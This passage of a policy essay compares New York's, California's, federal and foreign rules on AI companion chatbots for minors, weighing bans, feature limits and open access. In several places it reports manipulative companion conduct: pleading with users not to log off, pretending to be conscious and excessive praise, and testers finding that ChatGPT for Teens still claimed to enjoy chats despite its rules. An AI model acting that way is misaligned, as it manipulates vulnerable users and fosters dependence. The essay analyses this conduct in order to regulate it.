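The law could also cover software that prepares teenagers for real friendships. Noora, the practice chatbot for autistic people, opens with remarks such as "I'm feeling really tired lately". In Leo's practice session, the character playing Adam sounded hurt. Both seem to present a human character with emotions. The law exempts some single-purpose tools, such as those for customer service or technical assistance, but it doesn't mention conversation practice or fiction writing. The attorney general can issue rules that might resolve this, but a cautious company may stop offering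 such tools to minors before then.

In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The answer matters to companies because they face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Before the final amendments, the Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill would cover tutoring and accessibility tools. The final law exempts narrow research and technical tools, but not a general chatbot that also helps with homework.

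A company can offer the 12 features only to users it has determined are not minors. It may accept a user's claim to be under 18, but it can't rely on a user's claim to be an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't depend on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

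### A federal ban, and rules in other countries

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would stop companies from providing AI companions to anyone under 18. A Senate committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. The version reported in May defines an AI companion more narrowly, as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also shows affection, responds to emotional disclosures, or presents itself as a sentient being, character or social entity. ChatGPT might meet this definition when a pupil describes a break-up but not when it helps the same pupil with algebra.

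The GUARD Act hasn't become law. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four other online safety proposals for children, some covering chatbots, and that several senators called a package the House had already passed "toothless". Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) reports that in mid-November senators still hoped to pass online safety measures through the annual defence bill.

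| Law or bill | May minors use companions? | Who gets the protections? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Yes, with reminders | Users known to be minors | In force, but its rules for minors end on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Yes, with limits and fewer emotional claims | Minors, or everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | Signed; main duties start on 1 July 2027 |
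| New York S9051-B | Yes, without the 12 features | Everyone the company hasn't determined to be an adult | Signed; starts on 1 January 2027 |
| GUARD Act | No | Minors, after companies verify ages | Approved in committee |

Many more state laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are seeking wording in these bills that would exempt some of their key products. If general chatbots were exempt, the laws would not cover the chatbots teenagers use most.

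Other countries have used consent, age checks and disclosure. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed requiring a guardian's consent before minors use emotional companionship services. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to check ages before providing sexual or self-harm material. Britain's Online Safety Act didn't clearly cover every private conversation with a chatbot, and in February 2026 the government said it would close that gap. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious, and it prohibits systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent.

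### Why ban companions for minors?

The best argument for a ban is that the most serious feared harm would be slow and hard to undo. If teenagers get less practice at friendship because of companions, the damage might become clear only when today's 13-year-olds are adults, and they can't repeat their adolescence. Waiting for that evidence would mean exposing them to the possible harm.

A ban on minors is also easier to enforce than a list of prohibited features. An inspector can test a ban by trying to open an account as a 14-year-old. Enforcing a rule against excessive praise means judging every conversation, including whether a phrase like "super brave" goes too far. Even companies that write sensible rules can't always make their models follow them. Testers found that ChatGPT for Teens still claimed to enjoy their chats. And as long as companies earn more from attached users, they have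 a reason to replace each prohibited tactic with one the law doesn't list.

Supporters of feature rules can accept much of the case for a ban and still object that it removes too much. A ban would take a character away from a teenager who writes adventure stories with it, as well as from one who can't stop confiding in it. Feature rules can stop the character from pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye, while still allowing the stories. They also cover a general chatbot that a teenager uses as a friend, without taking away its help with homework. Common Sense Media advises against companion apps for anyone under 18, yet its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) supported New York's bill.

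The case for leaving access open is based on differences between teenagers. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that parents can respond to those differences better than a single rule can. Ambrose wants Congress to require devices to offer an opt-in "child flag" that a parent would set once and that apps with age-restricted content would have to check for. Parents could also set time limits and privacy controls, the government would fund research, and companies would respond properly to suicidal conversations.

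Thao Ha and her co-authors at Arizona State University also oppose discouraging AI use altogether, although they fear that it displaces friendship. According to ASU News, they want more relationship education and counselling, and more opportunities for young people to discuss relationships openly. These measures address the reasons teenagers turn to companions, which neither a ban nor a list of features does. They also cost public money, and schools already have too few counsellors.

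### When the age check is wrong

Some of the teenagers who advised Ha's team said that age verification is ineffective and doesn't reflect their needs. A small group can't establish how often checks fail, but teenagers are well placed to know how their friends get round them.

Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 200 of them minors, and its age check classifies 90% of each group correctly. The check would misclassify 20 minors as adults and 80 adults as minors.

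Under a ban, the 80 adults lose their companion unless they can prove their age. Under New York's rules, they keep a chatbot with no memory of last week's conversation. The 20 minors get the adult product either way, and they may be the most attached users, since those users had the strongest reason to get past the check. An opt-in flag would wrongly restrict few adults, but it would miss every teenager whose parents hadn't set it.

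Only rules for users of all ages would protect those 20 minors, and there is a good case for applying some of the rules to everyone. Adults gain nothing from a companion that pretends to be conscious outside a story or begs them not to log off, so a company can remove those lines without knowing a user's age. Limits on memory and time are different, because adults may reasonably want to choose them for themselves.

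### Identity checks and private conversations

Age checks raise particular privacy concerns for AI companions because people tell companions things they tell nobody else. The digital-rights group EFF objects that the GUARD Act would tie access to users' real identities through financial records or verified device accounts. Millions of Americans lack current identification or an account at a major bank, and others may avoid a service that links their name to what they tell it in private.

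These objections apply less to a device signal that reveals only an age bracket, or to a check that leaves the user anonymous. Such methods reduce the loss of privacy under both bans and feature rules. An error still matters more under a ban because it removes access entirely, and companies facing large fines may demand stronger proof of age. EFF says the GUARD Act's maximum penalty is $250,000 per violation and warns that small developers may block younger users.

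For the 15-year-old who can't tell his father that he might be gay, a ban would end his conversations with a companion. Parental controls might let his father read them or switch the app off. California's default would let him talk for up to two hours a day without linking a parent's account, though he couldn't change the limits. This would give him more privacy than leaving the decision to his parents.

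### Teenagers who would go elsewhere

A ban can be useful without stopping every teenager, but it would probably work better on casual users, who have the least at stake, than on those most at risk of dependence. Teenagers who use companions mainly for entertainment or out of curiosity might not bother to look for another app. A lonely teenager who has talked to the same character every night for a year has much more reason to look.

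Teenagers who keep looking for a companion after a ban may find an app that ignores the law or checks ages badly. They could also give a general chatbot a name and a personality, if the law doesn't cover it. Rules that restrict features create some of the same pressure to switch apps. If a companion that follows New York's rules seems cold, a teenager may prefer one that still asks about her day. Open access gives teenagers the least reason to switch, but it also lets them choose the most manipulative app from the start.

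How many users move to unregulated apps should depend partly on what the legal product still offers. A companion that helps with a story, answers kindly and then says a plain goodbye may be good enough to keep most users. Regulators could check this by tracking the use of unregulated apps and complaints about regulated ones after New York's law takes effect.

### Teenagers with nobody else to talk to

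EFF's example of a legitimate user is an isolated teenager whose family thinks a companion helps him practise social interaction. One teenager told Ha's team that "AI is cheaper than a therapist".

The evidence doesn't show that losing an AI companion would make most isolated teenagers lonelier. The two-week break from AI assistants and the Replika programme for very lonely students provide little evidence of how losing a companion overnight would affect a 14-year-old who has nobody else to talk to.

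That uncertainty is a reason not to impose a sudden ban on AI companions for all under-18s. It is also a reason not to leave access unrestricted, because isolated teenagers are the least likely to have a friend or parent who notices that they have stopped sleeping. Limits on time and manipulation would let these teenagers keep some of the comfort while making them less dependent on the companion, and counselling could give them a person to talk to.

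Rules on companions' features are therefore the best starting point. California's defaults are safer than New York's broader prohibitions until New York allows rehearsal and fiction. The case for a ban is stronger for younger children, who have more trouble understanding what a companion is and are less likely to need one for a private question. It would become stronger for older teenagers too if long-term studies found that their friendships suffered even when companions followed the rules. Whatever the age limit, the law should require companies to notify existing users and help them find a person to talk to before their access ends.
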